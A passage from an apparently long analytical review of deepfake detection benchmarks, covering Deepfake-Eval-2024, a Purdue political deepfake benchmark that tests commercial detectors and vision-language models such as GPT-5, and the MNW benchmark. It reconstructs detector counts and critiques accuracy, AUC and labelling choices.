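The drops that the abstract reports for audio (48%) and images (45%) match the printed scores to within rounding, so only the video figure is inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that an earlier draft listed GenConViT's AUC as 0.37 instead of 0.63. If someone reads a detector's scores backwards, treating high as genuine and low as fake, its AUC becomes one minus the correct value, which here is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37.

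Three statements in the paper fit an AUC of 0.37 for GenConViT, not 0.63. The average fall comes to the stated 50% only with 0.37. The paper also gives 0.58 as the highest AUC of any open-source detector for video, audio or images, which can't be right if GenConViT reached 0.63. Finally, it reports that fine-tuning raised the video detectors' AUC by an average of 57.6%. The gain is about 58% starting from 0.37, but only 27% starting from 0.63. The researchers don't mention a correction, so the 0.37 figure remains an inference.

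The correct AUC is probably 0.63, not 0.37. GenConViT classified 60% of the clips correctly, which would be strange if it usually rated real clips as more likely to be fake than the fake ones, as an AUC of 0.37 would mean. *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) separately tested GenConViT on 100 of the videos and reports an AUC of 0.615. That sample is small, but 0.37 is far outside its margin of error. The same paper still cites the fall of about 50% when it introduces the test.

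A relative fall in AUC is a poor measure anyway, because an AUC of 0.5 already means guessing. A perfect detector that became completely useless would show a fall of only 50%. It makes more sense to ask how much of a detector's advantage over guessing disappeared:

$$\text{share of advantage lost} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{old}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{new}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{old}} - 0.5}$$

By this measure GenConViT lost 72% of its advantage, and the other two lost essentially all of it. The correct result is milder than the headline figure for one detector, but bad for all three. GenConViT missed half the fakes and flagged 31% of the genuine clips as fake. FTCN and Styleflow classified 51% and 52% of clips correctly, slightly less than the 53% that a detector would get by calling every clip genuine.

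The comparison doesn't show how much of the fall is due to newer or more realistic fakes. The old scores come from collections that the detectors' makers chose for reporting their results, and some detectors had trained on related clips. The 2021 results showed that detectors can lose most of their advantage when they are simply tested on another research collection. The researchers also left out any file that a detector couldn't process, for example because it found too few frames with a face, so the scores may exclude some of the most difficult clips.

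### Fine-tuning and commercial detectors

The researchers then fine-tuned the same detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%.

| Detector | Accuracy as released | Accuracy after fine-tuning | AUC as released | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 60% | 75% | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | 51% | 65% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | 52% | 53% | 0.51 | 0.56 |

GenConViT now missed 35% of the fakes and flagged 17% of the genuine clips. Its improvement suggests that much of its original failure came from its training data rather than its design. Better data isn't always enough, though, since Styleflow improved only slightly.

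The training and test clips came from the same platforms, users and year, so the test gives little evidence of how well detectors would perform on fakes from the following year. Some of the gain may also come from differences unrelated to forgery. The genuine videos averaged 97 seconds and were most often widescreen, while the fakes averaged 60 seconds and were most often vertical. Cropping to the face would hide the aspect ratio from a detector, but the detector could still use associated differences in resolution or compression to tell real from fake.

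Seven organisations that worked with TrueMedia, including Hive, Reality Defender and Sensity AI, supplied the versions of 22 commercial detectors current in December 2024. Their contracts required the researchers to keep the results anonymous. To save money, they tested every detector on part of the collection, then ran only the best two for each medium on all of it.

The best commercial video detector was right on 78% of the clips and had an AUC of 0.79. The next was right on 66% and the third on 59%, about the same as GenConViT without fine-tuning, so a customer who didn't test products before choosing one could have bought something no better than free software. The best detector was slightly more accurate than the fine-tuned GenConViT but had a slightly lower AUC. Deepfake-Eval-2024 suggests that the companies' advantage comes mainly from their choice of training data, which is plausible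 but hard to confirm without knowing what they trained on.

The best commercial detectors scored 89% on audio and 82% on images, both higher than on video, although a table in the supplement lists an image detector at 86%.

### Which clips the detectors got wrong

To look for causes, the researchers reviewed the test videos by hand and noted features associated with lower accuracy. Three of these features concern how the fake was made.

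| Kind of video | Accuracy compared with other videos, as released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently generated by a diffusion model | 21% lower | 5% lower |
| Some faces altered, others real | 31% lower | 17% lower |
| Objects, places or bodies altered | 17% lower | 35% lower |

Diffusion models, such as OpenAI's Sora, generate a whole video by starting from random noise and gradually refining it. Detectors trained on face swaps from 2019 had no such videos in their training data. Training them on some examples nearly closed the performance gap, which suggests that the lack of examples was most of the problem.

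Partly altered scenes are harder because many detectors combine evidence from the whole clip, so a real face next to a fake one pulls the score towards "genuine". Pu and colleagues noticed this in 2020 and based their scoring on the most suspicious face in each frame and only the most suspicious frames. If the alteration isn't to a face at all, a detector that crops to the face discards the alteration, and fine-tuning can't fix that. The gap for such videos grew after fine-tuning, probably because accuracy improved only on the other videos.

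For audio, Deepfake-Eval-2024 examined only the fine-tuned detectors, because the original ones were too inaccurate to show any pattern. Background music lowered accuracy by 18% and raised the miss rate by 26%, which is worrying because adding music takes no skill and people often add it to ordinary videos. Accuracy was also 7% lower for languages other than English and 35% lower for silent passages. The drop for silent passages is partly due to the test's design. Some detectors could handle only four seconds of sound, so the researchers cut the recordings into four-second pieces, and a silent piece of a faked recording presumably still counted as fake although it contained no voice to judge.

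Accuracy on images with overlaid text was 9% lower after fine-tuning, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. These are all associations that controlled tests would have to confirm. Detectors also made many errors on media with none of these features, and the researchers concluded that much of what misleads detectors is invisible to people.

### How the selection affects the scores

Users often submitted a clip to Deepfake-Eval-2024 because they couldn't tell whether it was real, so the collection probably has more difficult items than an ordinary feed. The paper's claim that the benchmark represents the real threat, as an ideal one should, is therefore too strong. A detector will probably raise more false alarms on real footage that people found suspicious than on unremarkable videos. It could do better or worse on the fakes than it would on those in an ordinary feed, because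 the collection lacks both crude fakes that nobody bothers to check and convincing ones that nobody doubts.

The filters then removed other kinds of difficult clips, leaving only those with a visible face that were clear enough for a person to label. This excludes blurry, repeatedly compressed videos in which nobody can make out the mouth, although such videos are common in circulation and hard for detectors. The best commercial detector's 78% accuracy was measured only on the remaining clips, but a newsroom also receives the kinds that TrueMedia's labellers could not label.

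The labels may favour detectors on some clips and penalise them on others. When no source settled whether a recording was real, labellers marked it as fake only if at least two commercial detectors rated it more than 80% likely to be fake and there was some other reason for suspicion. A cloned voice that the detectors missed would therefore usually be labelled "unknown" and excluded from the test. Deepfake-Eval-2024 acknowledges that this could make the audio set easier, so the 89% is not good evidence that fake audio is easier to detect than fake video.

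For video, the rule about lips creates the opposite risk. If a lip-sync deepfake was flawless and the labellers couldn't find the original, they might have labelled it genuine. If a detector then correctly flagged it, that would have counted as a false alarm. Nobody knows how often this happened, but it becomes more likely as lip-sync software improves.

Some labels also depart from the definition of a deepfake. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that some of the "fake" images looked like real photographs edited with ordinary software. The labelling instructions are inconsistent about such edits. Under one part, a photo with a swapped sign should be marked "unknown" unless there is evidence of AI, while under another, altered text in a sign should be marked "fake".

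The comparison with human analysts is the weakest part of the paper. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* reports that detectors fall short of the accuracy of forensic analysts, which it puts at 90% or more. The researchers inferred this figure rather than measuring it, based on their labellers disagreeing on less than 10% of items. But two people who follow the same rules can agree and both be wrong, for example if they accept a flawless lip-sync because the lips look right. The majority votes that Soprano and colleagues collected failed in this way.

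The labellers could also search for the original footage, read fact checks and look at the comments under a post, while the detectors had only the file. Agreement of more than 90% shows that the labels are fairly consistent, but it doesn't show how well people would do with only the file.

### Later scores

Part of the gap between free and commercial detectors came from how the researchers had trained the free ones. One of their image detectors adds a single trainable layer to a general-purpose vision model and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. After fine-tuning, it labelled every image fake and scored 63% because that was the share of fakes in the test set. Castaneda and colleagues also built on existing vision models, but they chose different ones, trained the whole network and searched for better settings. Two of their versions reached 81%. The best commercial detector reached 82%,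 a difference too small to be meaningful on 789 test images. Castaneda and colleagues caution that the collection is small and that results on it may not carry over elsewhere.

Audio detectors have improved too. Researchers usually score them by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses the same share of fakes as it falsely flags of genuine recordings. In the original tests, detectors as released had rates of 43% to 55%, and the best fine-tuned one had a rate of 15.4%. *Can External Sources Help the Knowledge Cut-off Issues in Audio Deepfake Detection?* (2025) reports about 15% on four-second clips and 12% on longer ones without fine-tuning. That system compares each new recording with similar labelled examples from the benchmark's training portion, so it still needs examples from the same source but doesn't have to be retrained when new ones arrive. *Post-training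 for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2025) tested speech detectors on several collections and found Deepfake-Eval-2024 the most difficult.

The highest 2026 scores come from *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, in which Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested the April 2026 version of a detector made by their own company, BitMind. BitMind runs a competition that rewards some participants for generating fakes that evade detection and others for submitting detectors that catch them, and it builds its product from the results. On images, the detector had an AUC of 0.915 and was right 85.8% of the time. On 814 videos, the same number as in the benchmark's test portion, its AUC was 0.822.

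That score matches the fine-tuned GenConViT's, although the product was not trained on the benchmark. It also exceeds the 0.79 of the best commercial detector from 2024, but Miyachi and Uys call the improvement marginal at most because their margin of error runs from 0.791 to 0.848. At its standard threshold, the product classified 73% of the videos correctly, compared with 78% for the 2024 detector. It correctly identified 370 of the 429 genuine clips but only 224 of the 385 fakes.

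Miyachi and Uys also report that the detector catches 58% of fake images but only 24% of fake videos when its threshold is strict enough to flag just 1% of genuine clips, as a platform might want. If 100 of 10,000 videos were fake, the detector would catch 24 of them and wrongly flag 99 genuine ones, so about four in five of its alerts would be false.

The gap in scores between collections has also persisted. BitMind's specialised face detector had an AUC of 0.9985 on Celeb-DF and 0.947 on clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, after the company removed clips that resembled its training data. Its general video detector scored 0.822 on the user-reported clips and 0.918 on a collection of wholly generated videos.

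TrueMedia's clips all circulated in 2024, and newer fakes may be harder to detect. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) used another sample based on user reports, 10,866 AI-generated images from posts with Community Notes between 2023 and 2025. It tested existing detectors, without retraining them, on each year's images separately. The share of AI images that they caught fell from year to year, while the share of genuine images that they wrongly flagged stayed about the same. Users may therefore not realize that an old detector is getting worse, because they notice false alarms on their own pictures far more readily than fakes that the detector misses.

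## The Political Deepfakes Incident Database: fakes that reached the public

The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, compiled by researchers at Purdue University, contains political fakes that drew attention in the news or on social media, whereas Deepfake-Eval-2024 consists largely of clips that people submitted to a checking service. In October 2025, Lin and colleagues published a benchmark of 232 images and 173 videos from the database, posted between 2018 and September 2025.

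GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model, ranked the fake and genuine videos better than any specialised detector, perhaps partly because it recognised fakes that journalists had already exposed. The published accuracy figures are misleading, because a program that labels every video fake is more accurate than most of the detectors.

### How a clip gets into the database

Walker, Schiff and Schiff began the database in June 2023, as they describe in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024). They started from news reports about prominent deepfakes and followed links to other articles and posts. They wanted fakes that had "gained public attention", because many earlier studies had used fakes made by researchers. They concentrated on the United States and on English-language sources, and left out audio-only recordings. For each incident, they noted who shared the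 fake, whether that person presented it as real, what it seemed intended to achieve and whether anyone reported harm.

By October 2025 the database held 939 images and 502 videos. The team now also checks five social media platforms every week, using separate Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts because the platforms' algorithms may show them different content. The database also draws on other collections, including PolitiFact's. It records genuine clips that people have called fake as well as actual fakes. These genuine clips are useful for testing detectors, because a detector used in a newsroom has to handle such disputes.

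About 46% of the benchmark's videos came from X. Three-quarters last less than a minute, and most have a resolution below 720p, the lowest resolution usually called high definition. Most of the fakes date from 2023 and 2024, but 18.5% of the fake videos are from 2018 to 2020, when deepfake tools were much cruder.

Many fakes that reach the public are not meant to fool anyone. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) examined the database after it had grown to 3,053 reports and estimated that about 39% of 1,059 videos showed scenes that could pass as news footage, most often a speech. The rest were mostly satire or fantasy, such as politicians dancing or appearing in films. The estimate is rough because the researchers sorted the videos by keywords, and the results matched manual sorting for only 78% of a sample of 60. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political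 Deepfakes* also draws on the database and reports that deceptive deepfakes are only a fraction of political ones, even around elections.

A detector's overall score on such a mixture may therefore be a poor measure of how well it catches forged speeches. Lin and colleagues don't report results for deceptive fakes separately.

### What the benchmark counts as fake

Lin and colleagues labelled all the material themselves, in two stages, because outside verification covered only a "modest subset" of it and many of those verdicts were "unclear either way". They report this in their methods section, but they also describe the benchmark's items as externally verified.

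Ten hired annotators without expertise in deepfakes judged each item as real, fake or uncertain. They could use the picture and the details of its post, but could not search online or run a detector. Researchers who specialise in political deepfakes then reviewed every item that fewer than eight annotators had called fake, and every item that at least one had called real. They consulted fact checks, used their knowledge of American politics, and dropped the few items that remained ambiguous.

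The resulting labels are probably more reliable than judgements based on the picture alone, but the instructions counted edited photographs, memes, cartoons and cheap fakes as fake, along with deepfakes. The general-purpose models had to estimate how likely each item was to be "AI-generated", so a model that correctly attributed a crudely spliced video to ordinary editing software would have been marked wrong. The paper doesn't report how many items this affects, and the models' miss rates on actual deepfakes could be lower than the published ones.

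The experts labelled clips that mix real and fake material by their main message, so a genuine news report about a deepfake could count as real even though part of the picture is fake. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that either label could be unfair to some detectors. They also removed real footage with a faked soundtrack, because most of the detectors analyse only the picture. This makes the comparison fairer but excludes fakes such as a cloned voice laid over genuine footage of a politician.

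### Frequency patterns in genuine and fake clips

The team checked how far this material differs from research collections by comparing patterns too faint for most viewers to notice. Any picture can be described as a sum of repeating patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine grain. Image generators, cameras and compression each change the strength of some of these patterns.

The researchers took all the images and one random frame from each video, shrank or enlarged them to 224 by 224 pixels, and used a neural network to remove noise. Subtracting the cleaned picture from the original left mostly the noise. They then measured the strength of each frequency in this remainder and averaged it over a group of pictures:

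$$S(k,l) = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}|F_i(k,l)|^2$$

Here *I* is the number of pictures in the group, and *Fᵢ(k,l)* measures how strongly the pattern with *k* cycles in one direction and *l* in the other appears in picture *i*. The team separately calculated these averages for genuine and fake items and compared them with those of three groups of laboratory material: conventional deepfakes, images from older generators and images from diffusion models.

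The genuine political items differed substantially from the genuine pictures in all three laboratory groups, and the political fakes differed even more from the laboratory fakes. The genuine items were most similar to the source footage for conventional deepfake collections, possibly because much of both came from YouTube.

Lin and colleagues attribute the differences among the fakes to repeated processing by platforms and the wide variety of tools used to generate them. The comparison can't separate these causes. Resizing also changes the frequencies, by an amount that depends on the original resolution, and captions and cartoons have their own patterns. The averages for genuine items come from only a few dozen pictures. Still, the result gives reason to expect detectors trained on laboratory collections to produce false alarms as well as misses.

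### Reconstructing the counts

The paper reports each detector's accuracy, AUC and miss rate, but not its false alarm rate. Readers can calculate the false alarm rate from the other figures if they know how many videos are fake and how many are genuine.

The paper's text lists 146 fake videos and 27 genuine ones, but the reported results fit 141 and 32. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a free model that called every video fake according to the paper, scored 81.50%, which is 141 out of 173. With 146 fakes, it would have scored 84.4%. The miss rates of the other tools tested on the whole set also correspond to whole numbers of clips out of 141.

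Take Hive Moderation, a commercial detector with an accuracy of 44.51% and a miss rate of 65.96%:

- It missed 0.6596 × 141 = 93 fakes, so it caught 48.
- It was right on 0.4451 × 173 = 77 videos in all.
- It therefore cleared 77 − 48 = 29 of the 32 genuine videos.

The counts below come from the same calculation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes labeled fake and the share of genuine clips labeled genuine, so a detector that labels every clip the same way scores 50%.

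| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine clips cleared | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everything fake | 141 of 141 | 0 of 32 | 81.5% | 50% | 0.500 |
| Hive Moderation | 48 of 141 | 29 of 32 | 44.5% | 62% | 0.780 |
| AI or Not | 117 of 141 | 13 of 32 | 75.1% | 62% | 0.594 |
| GPT-5 | 89 of 141 | 30 of 32 | 68.8% | 78% | 0.853 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 102 of 141 | 26 of 32 | 74.0% | 77% | 0.800 |
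| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 106 of 141 | 22 of 32 | 74.0% | 72% | 0.797 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 95 of 141 | 24 of 32 | 68.8% | 71% | 0.718 |
| PG-FDD (best academic AUC) | 126 of 132 | 3 of 28 | 80.6% | 53% | 0.737 |
| CNNDetection (best government AUC) | 4 of 143 | 23 of 23 | 16.3% | 51% | 0.660 |

The academic and government detectors have different totals, partly because some of them need a visible face and skipped videos without one. Skipped videos don't explain why the academic runs include 28 genuine videos, more than the 27 in the text, or why the government runs include 143 fakes, more than the 141 in the other tests. No single set of labels could produce all these totals, so the team probably changed the labels of a few clips between runs.

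### Why accuracy misleads here

Four out of five of the videos are fake, so accuracy depends much more on how readily a model says "fake" than on how well it tells fake videos from genuine ones. None of the commercial detectors or general-purpose models was more accurate than calling every video fake. GPT-5 was right on 63% of the fakes and 94% of the genuine videos. That made it far more useful than LLaVA-v1.5-13B, which never labeled a genuine video as genuine, even though GPT-5's accuracy was clearly lower.

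Lin and colleagues make this point too, and include the always-fake baseline as a warning. They report that one academic detector, F3Net, beat that baseline on images and videos combined, but the counts behind its separate image and video scores don't support this. F3Net correctly classified 296 of the 348 items it processed, while labeling them all fake would have been correct for 305. It labeled all 15 genuine images it examined as fake.

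The paper also reverses Hive's errors, saying that the detector's "elevated FAR" suggests a strong tendency to classify real videos as fake. But FAR here means false acceptance rate, the paper's term for the miss rate. Hive missed two-thirds of the fakes and flagged only three genuine videos as fake. Someone who trusted the paper's description might doubt Hive's warnings, when the videos that need a second look are the ones Hive passes as real.

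Hive's AUC was the highest of the three commercial video detectors, so much of the problem was the threshold. The version the researchers tested returned only a probability for videos, and they counted a video as fake if the probability was above 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught more fakes, though they don't report how many more false alarms it would have caused.

Incode (2025), which sells identity checks, has since used the accuracy figures to advertise its detector as having the "best video accuracy among commercial tools", at 77.27%, with a miss rate of 10.53%. The detector rejected some videos because it found no face or only a small one, so its results cover fewer clips. The two percentages and its AUC of 0.447 are consistent only if it labelled every genuine video it processed as fake. For every 22 videos it processed, 19 must have been fake and three genuine, and it caught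 17 of the fakes. Labelling every video as fake would have given an accuracy of 86% on the same videos.

Incode's chief executive, Ricardo Amper, repeated the figures in an article for The Hacker News, a security news site, where he correctly defined the false acceptance rate. He didn't mention the AUC, which was slightly worse than guessing. Lin and colleagues had noted that Incode designed the product mainly for identity checks, and asked readers not to treat the results as a ranking of the best tools.

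### Academic and government detectors

The twelve academic detectors were trained on a large collection of face images and tested without further training. They missed between 1.5% and 8.3% of the fake videos, which the paper calls favourable. But according to the reconstructed counts, each detector correctly identified only between zero and seven of the 28 genuine videos, so even the best flagged three-quarters of them as fake.

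The scoring rule probably caused many of these false alarms. The researchers took ten frames from each video. If any frame scored above 0.5, they averaged only the frames above 0.5, so one suspicious frame was enough for a verdict of "fake". Suppose that nine frames of a genuine video score 0.05 and one scores 0.55. The ordinary average is 0.10, but under this rule the video scores 0.55. If a detector wrongly flagged each genuine frame with a probability of 20%, and the errors were independent, it would flag a genuine video with a probability of

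$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Frames from the same video resemble one another, so the true effect is smaller. The rule is meant to catch videos with only a short altered passage, but it needs a stricter threshold than a plain average would. For detectors that analyse faces, the team also used the highest-scoring face in each frame, so frames with many faces were more likely to cause a false alarm.

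The three government detectors came from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two correctly identified every genuine video but detected almost none of the fakes. The third detected 106 of 143 fakes but correctly identified only six of 23 genuine videos, and had an AUC of 0.506. Developers had built all three for images from an older family of generators, and the programme had ended by the time of the test. The result therefore shows that these detectors don't suit current political video, but it doesn't show that government research is generally worse.

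### General-purpose models as detectors

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which their developers didn't train specifically to detect deepfakes. Lin and colleagues gave ten vision-language models the same ten frames per video and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the content was to be AI-generated. They combined the answers using the same one-frame rule.

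GPT-5's low false alarm rate is impressive under that rule, because it scored all ten frames at 50 or below for 30 of the 32 genuine videos. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more fakes but made more false alarms. The six free models did much worse, with video AUCs between 0.271 and 0.518.

An AUC of 0.271 means that a model usually rated genuine videos as more likely to be AI-generated than fake ones. Random guessing would rarely produce a value so far below 0.5 on a set of this size. The genuine and fake videos evidently differ in some visible way that misled the model, perhaps in subject or graphics. Other detectors could score higher because of the same difference, without recognising any sign of forgery.

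These results date from September 2025, and the companies have released newer models since. Later studies used different material, so their scores can't simply replace the ones above. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared five commercial services, seven vision-language models and 24 free detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images. The commercial services typically did best, followed by the vision-language models, though the best free detector had a higher AUC than any vision-language model. In the Purdue tests, GPT-5 had the highest AUC on images, narrowly ahead of the best commercial service, but the two sets of images are too different to show whether the specialised services have since pulled ahead.

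Deshmukh and colleagues had the same problem with accuracy because 79 of their 100 images are fake, so they ranked models by the Matthews correlation coefficient. It measures how closely verdicts match the truth and is zero for a model that calls everything fake. Several models with a high AUC did much worse on this measure at a threshold of 0.5, as Hive had on the political videos.

### Recognising a fake that fact-checkers have exposed

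A vision-language model can use information that an ordinary detector can't. Even from silent frames, it may recognise a politician, read a caption or watermark, or detect that the scene makes no sense. It may also draw on a news report in its training data that exposed the same clip.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the paid models did better partly because they can look things up online through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. But the paper doesn't report that anyone turned on web search. The team used the companies' programming interfaces, where the caller normally has to select web search, and the prompt asked only for a number. A model can search before returning a number, so retrieval can't be ruled out, but nothing in the published method supports it as the explanation.

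Training data could have helped the models identify the fakes even without any search. Most of the fakes date from 2023 and 2024, and many entered the database through news reports and fact checks. The models' training data probably included some of that coverage. Commercial detectors may have had a similar advantage, since their makers could have trained them on well-known political fakes.

There is a good case for letting a detector use such knowledge. Old fakes often return, as the Putin advertisement did three years after its release, and Full Fact's checkers often relied on resemblance to fakes already exposed. A platform that wants to stop a known forgery from spreading again doesn't care whether its software detects a flaw in the picture or recognizes the clip. For this purpose, a test made of old, well-documented fakes is realistic.

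If a benchmark is meant to predict how well a model detects new fakes, using news coverage of the old ones amounts to having seen the answers. When a forged speech first circulates, there is no fact check to remember or find, so a model that identified earlier fakes from their coverage could fail completely on it despite a high benchmark score. General knowledge, such as knowing that a politician was abroad on the day of the supposed speech, would still help with a new fake.

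The Purdue results can't show how much each kind of knowledge contributed. Comparing videos posted before and after each model's training data ended would help, but the paper doesn't break its results down by date. Most of the vision-language models' AUCs changed little when the researchers compressed, blurred or rotated the pictures. Lin and colleagues attribute this to large and varied training data, but a model that recognised a famous clip would be equally unaffected.

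*Beyond Static Artifacts* (2026) offers weak evidence that the models' strength is in something other than spotting flaws. It tested 13 vision-language models on questions about the visible signs of forgery in deepfake videos, and the leading commercial models in the test, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not perform best. The evidence is weak because neither is the model that came first on the political videos.

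### Searching for the original footage

A fairer test of retrieval would use new fakes, so that a search could find the original footage but not an article exposing the fake. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 222 manipulated videos on subjects such as sport, accidents and daily life. Some contained AI-generated material, including faces swapped with FaceFusion, the program used to make CharadesDF. For the others, professional editors cut, reordered or combined real footage to tell a false story.

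The researchers gave nine models a search system. Each model examined frames from a video, wrote a query, compared the videos it found with the one it was checking, and searched again if it couldn't yet explain what was false. Each video had three to five false points to identify.

| Type of manipulation | Points found by GPT-5.5 | Points found by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | 11% | 31% |
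| AI-generated passage inserted | 17% | 14% |
| Important part cut out | 73% | 68% |
| Unrelated footage combined into a story | 82% | 71% |
| Scale of an event exaggerated or played down | 99% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 found the most points, 61% of the total, and fully explained 43% of the videos. The models did well when editing made a video deceptive and poorly when a face or a generated scene did. Yu and colleagues found that the models often searched for irrelevant details, stopped too early or mistook generated material for ordinary editing. A swapped face may also lead a search to the wrong person.

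Scores on AI-generated material are low partly because the researchers kept only fakes that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to spot by looking, so neither model could succeed that way. The set also has no genuine videos, so it can't be used to measure how often a search leads a model to reject real footage. Even so, the results give no reason to assume that web access would be enough to detect a new face swap.

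### Political clips that nobody could remember

Another way to rule out memory is to use fictional politicians. Cakiroglu and colleagues generated 10,800 clips of fictional officials and protests with eight freely available video models, and collected 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and demonstrations. They tested six published detectors rather than vision-language models, and found AUCs between 0.448 and 0.781, roughly the range of the academic and commercial detectors on the Purdue videos. Detectors can therefore score at that level without recognizing famous fakes.

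The much larger number of genuine clips also allows a better estimate of the false alarm rate. At thresholds meant to flag 5% of genuine footage, the published detectors flagged between 10.6% and 15.1% of the real political clips. That is at least twice the intended rate, but far below the 75% to 100% that the academic detectors flagged in the Purdue team's test. The clips from official channels may have been easier to recognize as genuine than disputed clips from social media. Even so, the comparison suggests that political subject matter alone doesn't cause such high false alarm rates, and that the Purdue team's threshold and frame rule contributed to them.

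Cakiroglu and colleagues also built a detector, which reached an AUC of 0.941, but its performance depended heavily on the data. When they trained the same design on a different general collection, its AUC on the political clips was 0.791. The original version scored 0.715 on another set, which paired 71 real official statements with 213 generated videos. Frame rate alone separated real from generated clips with an AUC of 0.895, so differences in frame rate could have inflated the scores, but the detector did just as well when the rates matched.

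These clips have political content but never circulated. Nobody added misleading captions to them, filmed them off a screen or passed them from one platform to another. They also include no face swaps or lip-syncs. They can complement the Purdue videos but can't replace them.

### Few genuine clips, one country, famous people

The set has only 32 genuine videos, so each one changes the false alarm rate by about three percentage points. GPT-5 flagged two of them as fake, or 6%. Wilson's method estimates that the true rate on similar material is between about 2% and 20%. For a platform, that would mean between 20,000 and 200,000 false alarms per million genuine clips.

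The AUCs are uncertain too. A standard approximation gives a range of about 0.79 to 0.91 for GPT-5 and 0.70 to 0.86 for Hive, so GPT-5's lead over the best specialised detector may be partly luck. Relabelling even a few genuine clips could also change the order of detectors with similar scores.

Most of the material concerns American politics, and Lin and colleagues warn that much of it shows the same few politicians from a few ethnic backgrounds. Detectors could perform quite differently in a country whose languages, broadcasters and politicians are less common in training data. The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) summarises a Brazilian study that counted at least 40 fake political videos and images made with AI that went viral from February to June 2026. According to the summary, detection tools often missed them, but it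 gives no error rates to compare with the American results.

Deepfakes of famous people may be easier to detect. A detector can learn from thousands of hours of genuine footage of an American president, and a vision-language model can draw on it too. A local candidate, or a private person in a sexual deepfake, has no such public record, and probably no fact-checker has examined the clip either. The Purdue scores give little indication of how well any of these systems would detect deepfakes of people like these.

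## New benchmarks from Microsoft, WITNESS and governments

The Purdue videos mostly show famous people in American politics. Journalists in other countries have to check less familiar speakers, languages and kinds of recording. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), a report for the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes a supposed walkie-talkie conversation from Sudan's civil war. Detectors couldn't determine whether it was genuine, because radio speech differs in frequency from the recordings used to train them.

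In July 2025, WITNESS, Microsoft and Northwestern University released a benchmark that combines cases from journalists and human rights workers with a far larger collection of fakes that the researchers generated. The American standards institute NIST and the British Home Office have also announced deepfake tests, but their announcements contain no scores.

### Many generators, few samples from each

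In *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) argue that older collections hold too many fakes from too few generators. Each generator leaves its own faint traces, and most detectors do badly on traces they weren't trained on. The researchers therefore took small samples from as many generators as possible.

| Part of the first release | Generation methods | Files per method | Total |
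|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Images | 43 | 250 | 10,750 |
| Wholly generated video | 13 | 10 | 130 |
| Video impersonating a speaker | 14 | 10 | 140 |

These totals are approximate, because the paper's lists name 44 image generators and only 12 impersonation programs. Audio makes up 78% of the files and video only about 0.5%. Three-quarters of the audio files are copies of the others with hiss or background noise added or the speed changed.

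The argument for breadth is sound if the aim is to predict how a detector will do on generators outside the test. Suppose that a detector catches an average share *μ* of fakes, and that this share varies between generators with a standard deviation of *τ*. In a test with *G* generators and *m* clips from each, the standard error of the measured average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{G}+\frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\tau^2}{Gm}}$$

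With *μ* at 0.7 and *τ* at 0.2, a test with ten clips from each of 27 generators has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. A test of the same size with 90 clips from each of three generators has a standard error of 11.8 points. Using 10,000 clips from each of the three lowers it only to 11.5.

The calculation wrongly assumes that the generators are a random sample of those in use. Seven of the 13 programs for wholly generated video are versions of Kling or Pika, and versions of one product probably leave similar traces. A simple average also gives a little-used program as much weight as a popular one. Ten clips are too few to judge a detector on any single generator. If it catches eight of them, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 49% to 94%.

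Some of the images are harder to classify. In two of the sets, software replaced only part of each picture (inpainting), so most of the pixels carry no trace of AI. Another 250 images contain changes designed to mislead detectors. Roca and colleagues found that changes designed to mislead one detector often mislead others too.

The benchmark has grown since its first release. *MNW Benchmark Dataset*, the copy that Microsoft, Northwestern and WITNESS host on the sharing site Hugging Face, lists 15,250 images, enough for 61 generators at 250 each, but gives no new totals for video or audio. Microsoft's page for the benchmark dates the latest update to spring 2026. The researchers plan to update it every spring and autumn, according to daily.dev's *MNW Deepfake Detector Tracks Evolving AI Artifacts*, a summary of a magazine report.

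### Short videos without sound

Ten videos from one generator total about 1,200 frames, so each lasts four or five seconds at ordinary frame rates. The fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 averaged 60 seconds. Roca and colleagues kept the video collection small partly because some generators work only through a website, where someone has to make each clip by hand. They also wanted the set to be too small to help much with training.

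However, the generated videos can't be used to test how well detectors handle long videos. In *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, published by Tech Policy Press, WITNESS says the problems revealed by its 2025 cases included very realistic long videos and fakes produced in several steps.

Roca and colleagues removed the sound from every generated video because the benchmark covers audio separately. This is fair to detectors that analyse only the picture, but it discards useful evidence. The impersonation programs in the first release fit a mouth or face to a recording of speech, and a detector can sometimes expose such fakes by comparing the lips with the sound. Some newer generators, such as Google's Veo 3, also produce sound with the picture, so the silent copies omit part of their output.

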